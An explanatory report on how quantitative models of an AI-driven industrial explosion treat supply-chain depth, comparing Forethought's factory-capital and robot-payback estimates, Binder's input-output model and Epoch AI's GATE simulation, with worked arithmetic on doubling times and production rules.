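# How quantitative industrial-explosion models account for supply-chain depth

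## What these models estimate and why supply chains matter to them

An industrial explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth of physical production once machines can make more machines without human labour. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes robot factories that build more robot factories. The supply chain would reproduce as a whole, since no single robot is likely to copy itself. Machines spread over many factories would each make parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

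Several published models estimate how fast an industrial explosion could go, and many give a doubling time of about one year. By comparison, the world economy grows at about 3 per cent a year and takes roughly 23 years to double.

A steelworks can buy more furnaces, and a furnace maker can buy more steel, but nobody can manufacture workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, treats this as the main constraint on physical production. An extra factory is of little use today without people to staff it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. If robots and AI could do all the work, factories could produce labour too, and output could go back into making more of everything that production needs, including robots. Binder assumes no new technology beyond the robots and AI. The economists Trammell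 and Korinek likewise find that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically, even if nobody automated research.

All of this assumes AI that can do the work. With such AI, the fixed supply of human labor would no longer limit growth, but another input further back in the supply chain might limit it instead.

### Doubling times, and what doubles

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double. At a continuous growth rate g, it is 0.693/g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, so a rate of 0.7 a year gives a doubling time of about one year. This is growth of about 100 per cent a year, not 70 per cent, because continuous growth compounds at every instant and multiplies the quantity by e^0.7, or about 2.0, over twelve months. For an ordinary annual growth rate r, expressed as a decimal, the doubling time is 0.693/ln(1 + r). *AI and explosive growth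 redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) uses the usual threshold for "explosive growth", which is growth of the world economy above 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, the economy doubles every 2.6 years, much more slowly than in the one-year example.

The models also measure growth in different quantities. Forethought's headline figure is for the number of robots and other machines that do physical work, while Binder's is for physical output. *GATE* (2025) reports the results of a simulation by the research group Epoch AI, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, as growth of gross world product, the GDP of the whole world.

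Under balanced growth, every industry expands at the same rate, so robots, capital, electricity and output all double in the same time. The fastest such rate, with all output reinvested, is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it. Without balanced growth, these quantities grow at different rates. When Binder simulates the build-up from today's economy, electricity generation takes about four years to double, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

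Production of one good can double very quickly without implying that the whole economy will grow as fast. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that annual production was doubling every six months. But production started from a tiny base, and people build the robots with parts that take up very little of the existing economy's capacity.

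GDP needs the most care because it weights each good by its price. If machines make machines, their price falls steeply, so additional machinery adds less and less to measured GDP while slow-growing services make up more of it. For this reason, Binder declines to convert physical output into GDP. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider GDP growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a baseline. This contradicts annual doubling less than it seems to, because they forecast GDP over a fixed period, whereas Binder's figure describes physical output in an economy that has already automated its production.

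### The supply chain behind a cordless drill

*Supply-chain depth* is the number of successive production stages behind a finished good. For example, a cordless drill's motor contains copper wire, the wire is made from refined copper, the copper comes from ore, and the ore comes from a mine that uses trucks and crushers. The count is never quite exact because the chain loops back on itself. The mine's trucks, for instance, also contain copper wire. Economists handle these loops with an *input-output table*, which records what every industry buys from every other.

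*Input diversity* is the number of distinct goods a production process needs. Besides the motor, the drill needs magnets, bearings, gears, grease, screws, a trigger switch, battery cells and a control chip, and several of these cost a few cents. Diversity is separate from depth. A copper bar takes several stages to make, but each stage needs few inputs.

*Complementarity* is the degree to which a producer needs inputs together, so that more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. A second motor does not help a drill that has no battery. The *elasticity of substitution*, usually written σ, measures how easily producers can switch between inputs. It is the percentage by which they cut their use of one input relative to another when its relative price rises by 1 per cent. It is zero between motors and batteries but higher between copper and aluminium, because a motor can have aluminium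 windings. Binder's longer technical series of 2026, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, puts aluminium-wound motors at roughly 1.3 times the size and weight for the same power, which most industrial users could accept. A drill maker would need time to redesign the casing, though, so the elasticity also depends on how long producers have to adjust.

### Three production rules

A growth model needs a rule for calculating output from the quantities of inputs. In an example with two inputs, X and Z, the units are chosen so that X, Z and output Y all equal 1 today, and *a* is the share of today's costs spent on X.

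Under **fixed proportions**, also called the Leontief rule after the economist Wassily Leontief, the scarcest input sets output and any surplus of the other is useless:

Y = min(X, Z)

Under the **Cobb-Douglas** rule, 1 per cent more of X always adds about *a* per cent to output, however much X there is already. The elasticity of substitution is exactly 1:

Y = X^a · Z^(1−a)

The **CES function** (constant elasticity of substitution) covers the whole range, with a parameter ρ = (σ − 1)/σ:

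Y = [a·X^ρ + (1−a)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The CES function approaches fixed proportions as σ approaches 0, becomes Cobb-Douglas at σ = 1, and approaches perfect substitution as σ grows without limit. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper behind Epoch AI's model, applies a CES function to labour tasks and allows only negative ρ, which makes the tasks complements. Potlogea and Ho give the default as ρ = −0.65, or σ of about 0.6.

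The rules differ when some inputs grow and others do not. With the formulas above, output changes as follows:

| Rule | Half the inputs (by cost) grow tenfold, half stay fixed | 99% grow tenfold, 1% stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| CES, σ ≈ 0.6 | 2.1 times | 9.5 times |
| Cobb-Douglas | 3.2 times | 9.8 times |

The right-hand column matters most for supply chains. Under either of the smooth rules, an input that accounts for 1 per cent of costs can stop growing with little effect on output, at least for the first tenfold expansion, whereas under fixed proportions output stops growing too. The CES rule does eventually impose a ceiling on output, at 2.9 times its starting level with half the inputs frozen and about 1,200 times with 1 per cent frozen. The second ceiling is too far off to matter to anyone planning the next few doublings.

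Under all three rules, doubling every input doubles output. Complementarity therefore slows growth only when some input fails to keep up with the others. Binder holds each industry to fixed proportions, the strictest of the rules, and still finds a doubling time of about a year because every industry in the table can expand. The economists Jones and Tonetti study the opposite case, in which some tasks are "weak links". When they hold the set of automated tasks fixed in their accounts of past growth, productivity growth falls sharply, even though machines keep improving fast at the tasks already automated.

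A production rule also relates only the inputs that the model lists separately. If a model combines bearings, gears and chains into one dollar total for machinery, its results cannot show a shortage of bearings. So how a model counts inputs can matter as much as the elasticity its builders choose.

### How a long supply chain could slow growth

A long chain can tie up more capital. *Capital intensity* is the value of equipment and buildings needed per dollar of annual output, and growth depends on the total across all stages. In an example with invented numbers, the drill maker has $0.40 of capital per dollar of annual sales and spends $0.60 of that dollar on components. The component makers have $1 of capital per dollar of sales and spend half their revenue on materials. The materials firms have $2 per dollar and buy nothing further. Producing a dollar of drills a year then takes 0.40 +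 0.60 + 0.60 = $1.60 of capital. If the drills could themselves serve as the equipment and buildings at every stage, and all of them went into expansion, this economy would grow at 1/1.60, or about 0.63 a year before wear and tear, and double in 1.1 years. Counting only the drill factory's capital would give 1/0.40 = 2.5 a year and a doubling time of just over three months. Growth is slower here because the whole chain needs more capital, not because it has more stages, since splitting one factory into two firms would add a stage without changing total capital.

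A long supply chain can also add delay. Ore in a ship's hold and steel in a half-built factory produce nothing until the ore arrives or the factory is finished. The loss from this delay increases with the economy's growth rate. At ordinary interest rates the loss is modest. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a two-year construction lag adds about 10 per cent to capital costs at an interest rate of 5 per cent a year. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, however, the economy becomes almost five times larger during those two years, and capital tied up in construction misses all of that growth.

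The chain may also contain an input whose supply cannot expand. That input is labour today and could later be land or natural resources, which *GATE* can represent with an optional factor of production in fixed supply.

These possibilities involve two kinds of limit, and much of the disagreement about industrial explosions comes from confusing them. A *cost limit* makes an input more expensive to produce. If copper ore is poorer, miners must dig up and crush more rock per tonne of metal, using more trucks and energy, but buyers can still get the copper if they pay more. The harm is roughly proportional to the input's share of total capital. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a twentyfold rise in the capital needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year.

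A *quantity limit* caps how fast the supply of an input can grow at any price. Cobalt, which is used in some rechargeable batteries, is close to an example. It comes almost entirely as a by-product of copper and nickel mining, so its supply cannot grow faster than output from those mines, however much battery makers offer. The cost share of such an input is a poor guide to the harm a shortage could do, which depends on the production rule, and in particular on whether producers can do without the input. Battery makers already sell cells without cobalt, and a producer who switches to them faces a cost limit instead of a quantity limit.

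A scarce input can also support more growth than it first appears to. Binder points out that if people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move into it, and production can grow 20-fold before more workers are needed. Specialised parts are generally harder to move between uses than workers are.

Many quantity limits are temporary. Denain and Rivière calculate that current world output of precision reducers, the gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints, would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. They expect that ceiling to rise as suppliers build plants, so it is a quantity limit over six months but looks much more like a cost over several years.

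In the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a commenter and the series' author seemed to be considering different kinds of limit. The commenter suggested that doubling the output of leading-edge chips every year could be the main bottleneck. The author replied that chips make up too small a part of the required capital, even on pessimistic cost assumptions. The commenter answered that the issue was whether any amount of spending could scale up so complex an industry so quickly. The small capital share answers the commenter's concern if chips face a cost limit, but not if they face a quantity limit. The author conceded that he had not looked at chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

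### The main estimates

The four figures below estimate different things. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots, which is central to the other physical estimates. They also assume that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. In GATE, AI can replace human labour in every task without a robot body. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is unrealistic and presents the outputs as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions. GATE's growth rates range from 6 to 60 per cent a year, equivalent to doubling times of about 12 years and 1.5 years.

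| Estimate | What doubles or what the authors project | Headline figure | Unit in which inputs are counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, 2025 | Number of robots | Doubles in about 1 year at first | Dollars of capital |
| Epoch AI, GATE, 2025 | Gross world product | Grows at 2–20 times the usual 3% a year during automation | Labour tasks, plus one total for capital |
| Binder, 2026 | Physical output | Doubles in about 1 year | Dollars of goods from each of 402 industries |
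| Denain and Rivière, 2026 | Humanoid robots made per year | 5–10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030 | Parts per robot |

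## Estimates from factory values and robot payback times

In a Forethought note they describe as rough, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar count every input in dollars and estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. They compare the value of US factories with the value of what those factories produce, and they calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. Both estimates assume today's physical technology and cheap, plentiful AI that does cognitive work about as well as the best humans.

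### Factory capital divided by yearly output

A factory's *value added* is its sales minus what it pays other firms for parts, materials and services. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, all of it as new factories and machines, it can produce its own equivalent in a year. If it adds half a billion, it needs two years. Forethought applies this to US manufacturing in 2022, with figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts:

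$5.4 trillion of physical capital / $2.6 trillion of value added a year ≈ 2.1 years

The note gives the figures in billions, but they must be in trillions, since US GDP was about $26 trillion in 2022 and manufacturing accounts for roughly a tenth of it. The ratio is the same either way. A more confusing error is in the note's summary table, which puts value added in the numerator and so gives 0.48 a year, a growth rate rather than a doubling time. The table also inverts the robot calculation, though the worked text has both fractions the right way up.

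Today's factories would take two years to build a second set if nobody switched on the new machines until the whole set was complete. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, capital grows continuously at 0.48 a year and doubles in 0.693/0.48, or about 1.4 years. But the calculation doesn't account for machines wearing out. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the growth rate would be 0.38 and the doubling time 1.8 years. The two corrections nearly cancel, so two years is a reasonable estimate.

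It also assumes that nobody consumes anything. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, an author of Forethought's note pointed out that doublings would take five times as long if people kept consuming the same share of output as they do today.

Forethought then adjusts the two-year estimate for construction time and labour. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but Forethought treats this as a small correction because determined builders have finished very ambitious ones in less. The ratio also leaves out the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital today. Forethought expects robots to be cheaper than people and thinks the gain from running factories day and night would outweigh the remaining labour cost.

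The labour correction looks small. US manufacturing employs roughly 13 million people, and buying a $100,000 robot for each would add $1.3 trillion to the capital stock and lengthen the basic figure from 2.1 to 2.6 years. If each robot did the work of six people, as Forethought assumes in its other calculation, the robots would add only about $0.2 trillion.

The gain from running day and night is less certain, because it differs along the supply chain. An assembly plant that works one shift could triple its output, but it would need three times as much steel, aluminium and silicon, and many of the plants that make these already run continuously. One LessWrong commenter noted that aluminium smelters and chip factories can't be shut down for long. Suppose half the capital in a chain already runs day and night and the other half can triple its output. The chain then needs two-thirds as much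 capital per dollar of output as before, which is a 1.5-fold gain.

The largest adjustment is for better management. Forethought thinks that superhumanly skilled AI managing factories could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, from two years to between six and twelve months. It concludes that the initial doubling time is "roughly 1 year or less", but without this adjustment the factory data imply about two years.

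Forethought bases its estimate of the productivity gain on differences between workers and between firms. It cites studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and others suggesting that raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations would multiply it by 1.7 to 3.7. Together these could justify a factor of six, which Forethought reduced because new factories are hard to build quickly. But such gains shorten the doubling time only if they raise output per machine. A better-run crew gets more steel out of a furnace only if the crew was limiting production, rather than the furnace. The gains also have to reach every stage of the chain, including those where engineers have already spent decades tuning the equipment.

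### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

For the other calculation, Forethought imagines that humanoid robots drop from the sky tomorrow, able to do any physical task a person can. A manual labourer in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work day and night, which triples its output, and with AI directing it as well as the most productive humans it could do twice as much per hour. Its work would therefore be worth about $240,000 a year. Humanoids cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000 to produce, and Forethought uses $100,000:

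$100,000 / $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

At the two ends of the price range the answer would be 1.5 months and 7.5 months.

Forethought considers five months too short, mainly because the robot's price includes only the rent on existing factory space. Once there are many robots, making more requires new factories, and building a factory costs far more than renting one for a short time. If owners normally spread a factory's cost over ten years but robots must double in one, the factory has to pay for itself in a tenth of the time, so this part of the robot's cost rises tenfold. Forethought judges that a two-year doubling time would be compatible with these higher costs, since a robot would produce "6X" as much in two years as in five months (4.8 times is closer), while factory costs would be only five times higher.

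The size of this effect depends on how much of a robot's price pays for wear on factories and equipment. If that share is s and the doubling time is T years, then:

T = 0.42 × [(1 − s) + s × 10/T]

The doubling time is 0.9 years if factory cost makes up 10 per cent of the price, 1.6 years if it makes up 50 per cent and 2.0 years if it makes up 100 per cent. Forethought's estimate of two years therefore corresponds to this last, extreme case.

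Suppliers affect the estimate because the gearbox maker and the steelworks would have to build new plants too. If the robot maker's own plant accounts for 10 per cent of the price and its suppliers' plants for another 25 per cent, the estimate is 0.9 years without the suppliers and 1.4 years with them.

Building factories quickly adds a further penalty. A new factory normally takes one to two years to build, and Forethought says that doubling the robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks, about 50 times faster than now. That multiple looks too high. A factory built in two months would fit within a five-month doubling, and that requires a speed-up of only 6 to 12 times. Still, nobody builds complex factories that fast today. Forethought thinks both penalties become minor at a doubling time of around two years, and it raises its estimate of the doubling time from five months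 to between one and two years.

The last adjustment shortens the doubling time instead. If half the cost of a robot is human cognitive labour, which AI would supply almost free, the doubling time halves to "about 1 year or less". Forethought gives this method less weight than the factory ratio, though.

Forethought is inconsistent about the initial doubling time. It expects the real figure to be at the shorter end of the range, because people would help build robots and existing factories could switch to robot production before new ones were needed. It also mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high. It then concludes that initial doubling times are likely to be "on the order of a few years", although both methods had just given a year or less. Elsewhere it gives "on the order of a year", and its later calculations start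 from one year. Only the two-year precedents support the longer figure, and people were running those industries. One to two years seems the fairest summary of the two calculations, with the lower end requiring a large gain from AI management.

### Faster doublings as production grows

The growth rate would stay constant if robot technology did, but producers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, a pattern known as an *experience curve*. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories produce twice as many and the growth rate doubles. Forethought found no reliable data for robots, so it collected estimates for other industries of how many times production must double before the cost halves. It expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles.

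The resulting acceleration is very strong. If the first doubling takes a year and costs halve with every three doublings, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, and thirty of them take less than five years in total. Some physical limit has to stop this, and Forethought looks for it in energy:

1. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Forethought allots 5 per cent of it, or 10^16 watts, to robots.
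2. A robot as efficient as a human body needs 100 watts, so the Earth could support 10^14 robots.
3. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 (10^5) humanoids so far, so their number could grow by a factor of a billion, or about thirty doublings.

The table shows how a billionfold expansion would change a doubling time that starts at one year. Forethought rounds the doubling times in its three cases to a few days, a few hours and less than a second.

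| Doublings of production that halve the cost | Where Forethought's table has this value | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not publish its raw data | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | The economy as a whole | 9 hours |
| 5 | Slow end of a group of mostly electrical industries | 6 days |
| 10 | Slow end of chemicals, energy and agriculture | 46 days |

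Forethought uses the calculation only to suggest that doubling times of days or weeks are possible, and the top row should not be taken literally. The figures are also not all comparable. According to the note, one of its sources measures cumulative research spending, while the others measure units produced. Using that source requires assuming that robot research would double whenever the number of robots did.

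The bottom row matters more for supply chains, because it falls outside Forethought's range of one to five. Forethought notes that its calculation leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure, and that one kind of capital with a worse experience curve and no substitute could hold back growth. Suppose a robot and the factory space it needs each account for half the cost of expansion. The robot's cost halves with every doubling, while the factory space takes ten doublings to halve in cost. After ten doublings, the robot costs almost nothing but the factory space still costs half of what it did, so together they cost a quarter as much as at the start. Growth is then four times faster, compared with a thousand times faster if everything had improved like the robots.

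Established industries also have fewer doublings left. Humanoids could expand a billionfold because hardly any exist, whereas the world already has many power stations. Forethought estimates that world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If costs halved every three doublings, that growth would shorten a one-year doubling time for power equipment to between two and a half and five weeks, compared with nine hours for a billionfold expansion. If costs halved every ten doublings, the doubling time would still be about five or six months. Since new robots need new power supplies, the slower figures for power equipment are a better guide to the whole system.

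Forethought's other evidence for very short doubling times is biological. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and fruit flies have brains. One LessWrong commenter replied that animals skip most of their supply chain by eating organic compounds that other organisms have already made, as if a factory could find finished components lying on the ground. By the commenter's figures, an organism needs about 1 megajoule of energy per kilogram of growth, while industry, which starts from rock, needs about 100. Forethought answered that duckweed makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles within hours or days. The commenter put duckweed's doubling time at 1.3 to 4.5 days and noted that it takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from water, so it has no ore to smelt. Duckweed shows that self-replication in days from raw inputs is possible when those inputs are gases and dissolved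 salts, but a metal robot's supply chain needs much more, including smelted ore.

Materials could also run short well before energy does. If each of the 10^14 robots weighed 60 kg, they would weigh 6 trillion tonnes in total, over five times the same commenter's figure of 1.1 trillion tonnes for everything humans have built. Forethought doubts that materials will be a limit, because shortages have never capped GDP growth. Another commenter replied that the economy has grown by only four or five factors of ten in the past 10,000 years. On that record, a resource bottleneck would be surprising during the next tenfold expansion but not during the next thousandfold expansion. That seems right, and it suggests that material shortages would have little effect on the first few doublings.

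### How dollar totals treat suppliers

A dollar total can account for the depth of a supply chain quite well, even without data on who buys from whom. In the earlier cordless-drill example, tracing the chain gave $1.60 of capital per dollar of drills. The drill maker, component makers and materials firms add $0.40, $0.30 and $0.30 of value, which sums to one dollar, so dividing their total capital by their total value added also gives 1.60.

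This works only if the total includes the whole chain. Without the materials firms, the drill example has $1.00 of capital and $0.70 of value added, and the ratio falls to 1.43. Forethought's data also leave out mining, power generation and transport. These industries need a lot of capital per dollar of value added, so omitting them makes the doubling time too short. For example, if they contributed a fifth of the value of new machinery and needed $6 of capital per dollar of value added, the ratio would rise from 2.1 to 2.9 and the continuous doubling time from 1.4 to 2.0 years. The data leave out construction too, which makes the doubling time too long because construction uses little equipment relative to its output. The net error is probably moderate, since Binder's industry-by-industry version of the ratio is also near one year.

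The missing industries weaken Forethought's reply to a commenter who objected that robots would make labour cheap but not energy or raw materials, whose prices would soar once demand grew. Forethought agreed that a longer investigation would be useful, but replied that its ratio already includes resource costs because it estimates how long the world's capital stock would take to double if all of it were used to mine materials and build factories. However, the ratio covers only US manufacturing, which buys its ore and electricity from other industries. The reply would be a good one if the ratio covered the whole economy.

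Forethought's reply about the price of materials is stronger. Society has spent only a small part of GDP on raw materials, which suggests that access to them has not held back growth much. Forethought accepts that materials and other inputs are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, but expects producers to spend some of their extra output on more materials. In this report's terms, it treats materials as a cost limit. The small share of GDP supports this view for gradual growth, but it is weaker evidence about whether supply could double every year.

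The same commenter argued that it could not, at least for mines. Exploration and feasibility studies take over a decade, planning and permits another 1.8 years, and construction and start-up 2.6 years. Forethought asked how much of this was bureaucracy and how much faster the work could go with ten times the spending. It also argued that a three-year build does not prevent annual doubling, because builders can start enough mines to have eight times as many three years later. This is correct, although seven mines would then be under construction for every working one. But the argument does not address exploration time. Demand grows about a thousandfold over ten years of annual doubling, so miners would already need to know where most of that ore is. The commenter also asked how anyone would finance the mines at very high interest rates. Forethought replied that the owners of AI would have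 enormous revenues and could build the mines with capital they already had.

An estimate in physical units avoids some of these problems. The commenter who compared industry with organisms estimated that industrial equipment takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram to produce and runs at 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. At 10 watts per kilogram, equipment uses as much energy as it took to produce in about four months, and at 1 watt in about three years. The commenter concluded that the time was several months to a year. This estimate includes the energy for smelting, so it fills part of the gap in the manufacturing data, and it falls in the same range. But it assumes an AI-run system in which supplies arrive exactly on time and every machine is always busy, which is optimistic for a long supply chain.

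Someone else noted that solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy needed to make new ones, and called this a hard limit for solar-powered factories. If all that energy continuously went into making more panels, the number of panels would double every 0.7 to 2.8 years, or more slowly if they also had to power everything else. Another reader replied that the limit holds for current panels but not for every possible technology. Forethought's initial estimate assumes current technology, so the limit applies to it, at least once solar provides most of the new power.

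The robot payback method leaves out no industry, because a robot's price already includes what its maker pays to suppliers, what they pay to theirs, and so on back to the mine. Its weakness is instead that the price reflects today's small production volumes. A bearing factory can supply a few thousand robots from existing capacity, but it would have to expand to supply millions. Until it did, bearings would be more expensive and the payback time would be longer. Mass production would lower the price, since makers of a few thousand robots a year pay for a lot of hand assembly and small orders. Over several years these savings could well be larger than the price increases from shortages, but in a sudden expansion the shortages would come first.

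Both methods also assume that capital of one kind can become any other. The $2.6 trillion of manufacturing value added includes breakfast cereal, medicines and petrol, and a cereal plant cannot make lathes. So in the first few years, the usable output is smaller than the total, and the true doubling time is longer. This error goes away once owners have built the right mix of factories, provided every input can expand.

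Neither calculation can show whether that condition holds. Davidson returned to the subject in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 podcast interview with his colleague William MacAskill. A reader commented that the bottleneck in manufacturing has always been tooling and supply chains, not design. Tooling means the moulds, dies and fixtures a factory needs to make a particular product. Part of this bottleneck is a shortage of skilled toolmakers, which abundant AI could relieve. The rest is specialised equipment that costs little compared with the factories that depend on it, so a shortage of it would barely change the $5.4 trillion total.

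## Estimates from economy-wide growth models

Economy-wide growth models group capital even more coarsely than Forethought does, usually into one total for the whole world. But they can describe the years when AI does only part of the work, and they can calculate how much people would choose to invest instead of assuming that nobody consumes anything. Epoch AI's GATE, the most detailed of them, divides labour into many tasks and places nearly all its bottlenecks among those tasks.

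### When an economy can produce its own labour

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) worked out what would happen if computers could take over people's jobs, and found that growth rates could rise tenfold or more. Once machines do all the work, the economy comes close to what economists call an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital:

Y = A·K

growth rate = s·A − δ

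Here A is output per dollar of capital, s is the share of output that people reinvest and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Forethought's factory ratio is a special case in which all output is reinvested (s = 1) and no capital wears out (δ = 0).

Growth accelerates if a larger economy also does more research. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments for explosive growth, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) summarises and criticises their case. Suppose that 1 per cent more of every input that the economy can accumulate raises output by α per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that research adds another 0.32 per cent, so growth accelerates whenever α is above 0.68. Inputs in fixed supply, such as land, could then account for nearly a third of production without preventing acceleration. Trammell and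 Korinek's 2023 survey covers both input accumulation and research.

The Foundation for American Innovation objects that an AK model's result is fragile, because growth eventually fades if α is even slightly below 1 and nothing else makes up the difference. This is true but matters little for the first few doublings. With α at 0.95, output per dollar of capital falls by only 29 per cent while capital grows a thousandfold. Its other objection, that increasing returns in one business need not add up to increasing returns for the economy, is more relevant to supply chains. A pizzeria may become more productive as it expands, but people want only so much pizza. A model with a single output cannot represent this limit, whether it comes from customers who want something else or suppliers who cannot keep up.

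### How GATE turns investment into growth

GATE has an imaginary social planner, who decides each year how to use the world's output so as to maximise the lifetime welfare of a typical household. Epoch AI describes a loop with five steps:

1. The planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on better chips and software.
2. Chips and software together supply *effective compute*, which is the number of computer operations adjusted for improvements in software. The planner uses some of it to train AI and the rest to run it.
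3. More training compute lets AI do a larger share of labour tasks.
4. The compute left for running AI determines how many "digital workers" there are for each of those tasks.
5. Human and digital labour combine with capital to produce output, and the planner divides this again.

The third step largely determines how fast the loop runs. Under the default settings, AI can do about 10 per cent of tasks at the start. That share begins to rise when training compute reaches roughly 10^30.6 operations. Each further tenfold increase in compute then automates about another 15 per cent of all tasks, until AI can do all of them at 10^36.5 operations.

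The hardest tasks also need a billion times as much compute per digital worker as the easiest. The default starting stock of compute for running AI, 10^28 operations a year, could run 10 trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest, compared with a human workforce of 3.6 billion.

The macroeconomic part of the model then calculates output. The amount of task i that gets done is the number of human workers on it, L_i, plus the number of digital workers, N_i, if AI can do that task:

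T_i = L_i + N_i for automated tasks, and T_i = L_i for the rest

A CES function combines all the tasks, numbered continuously from 0 to 1, into a single labour composite T:

T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

A Cobb-Douglas function combines the composite with ordinary capital K and an optional factor F, such as land, that nobody can expand:

Y = A·T^(1−α−μ)·K^α·F^μ

A is now a constant for general productivity, since GATE leaves out technological progress outside AI. The default value of α is 0.35. The default value of μ is zero, which switches off the fixed factor.

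Epoch AI bases the default ρ of −0.65 (an elasticity of about 0.61) on Knoblach and colleagues (2019), who estimate that the long-run elasticity of substitution between capital and labour for the whole economy is between 0.45 and 0.87. But GATE applies ρ to substitution between labour tasks. It sets the elasticity between capital and the labour composite at 1, which is above their range.

Finally, building capital quickly costs extra. To add an amount I_k of ordinary capital, the planner must spend:

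I_K = I_k + a·I_k²/(2K)

The default value of a is one year. Epoch AI says that at this value, if investors spend an amount equal to the whole capital stock in a year, adjustment costs absorb about 70 per cent of the spending. The formula gives the reverse, with about 73 per cent of the spending becoming capital and 27 per cent being lost.

### The ceiling set by tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose every task starts with one unit of labour. AI then supplies unlimited labour for a share f of the tasks, and the others stay as they were. With ρ negative, the unlimited tasks drop out of the sum, which leaves:

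T = (1 − f)^(1/ρ) = (1 − f)^(−1.54)

With half the tasks automated, this is the 2.9-fold ceiling from the earlier CES example.

If the people freed from the automated tasks spread themselves evenly over the remaining ones, each of those gets 1/(1 − f) units of labour, and the ceiling becomes:

T = (1 − f)^(−2.54)

GATE assumes by default that workers can move in this way, at no cost.

| Share of tasks with unlimited labour | Ceiling if workers stay put | Ceiling if workers move | Output if workers move but capital is fixed |
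|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 350 times | 45 times |

These ceilings limit the economy's size at a given level of automation, but not its growth rate while automation is still spreading. If AI takes over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling rises at a rate of 2.54x when workers move and 1.54x when they don't. If workers move and capital keeps up, growth of 20 per cent a year needs x to be about 8 per cent. When 30 per cent of tasks are already automated, that means automating another 5 or 6 per cent of all tasks a year. Under GATE's defaults, a tenfold increase in training compute every two to three years would be enough. Epoch AI puts the current trend at a tenfold increase every two years, so once automation starts to spread, very fast growth follows almost directly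 from the assumed link between compute and automation.

### What the simulations show

The simulations fit this arithmetic. In GATE's default run, Potlogea and Ho found that growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. For growth above 30 per cent a year, AI must be able to do about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. These shares include tasks that AI can do but isn't yet used for.

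Potlogea and Ho then tried to slow the model down with three optional additions:

- **Underinvestment in research.** The planner acts as if research spending had a tenth of its true effect, because AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries.
- **Uncertain investors.** The planner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will never do more than 30 per cent of tasks.
- **No job changes.** People whose task AI takes over never move to another one.

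With all three additions included, growth is still 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho see this as evidence that bottlenecks matter less than they had expected. But the additions concern the incentive to invest and the movement of workers. None restricts what suppliers can deliver, so the test provides little evidence about supply chains.

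They also write that much stronger complementarity between tasks typically fails to prevent the acceleration. The appendix they cite for this explains the default value of ρ and gives a permitted range from −5 to −0.2, but no growth rates for other values. Epoch AI has said that it plans to publish a sensitivity analysis. The ceiling formula gives a rough substitute. The table shows how fast the ceiling rises if AI takes over 8 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year:

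| Complementarity between tasks | Workers move | Workers stay put |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.2 (elasticity 0.83) | 48% a year | 40% a year |
| ρ = −0.65 (elasticity 0.61, the default) | 20% a year | 12% a year |
| ρ = −5 (elasticity 0.17) | 10% a year | 2% a year |
| Fixed proportions (elasticity 0) | 8% a year | 0% a year |

So Potlogea and Ho seem to be right as long as workers can move between tasks. Even under fixed proportions, people freed from automated tasks can work on the scarce ones. If they can't move, strong complementarity stops nearly all the growth. The run with the three additions does not cover this case, because it keeps ρ at its default. The right-hand column is also the better analogy for specialised parts, which are harder to move between uses. GATE would be hard to use for cases close to fixed proportions anyway, because its solution method becomes unstable there.

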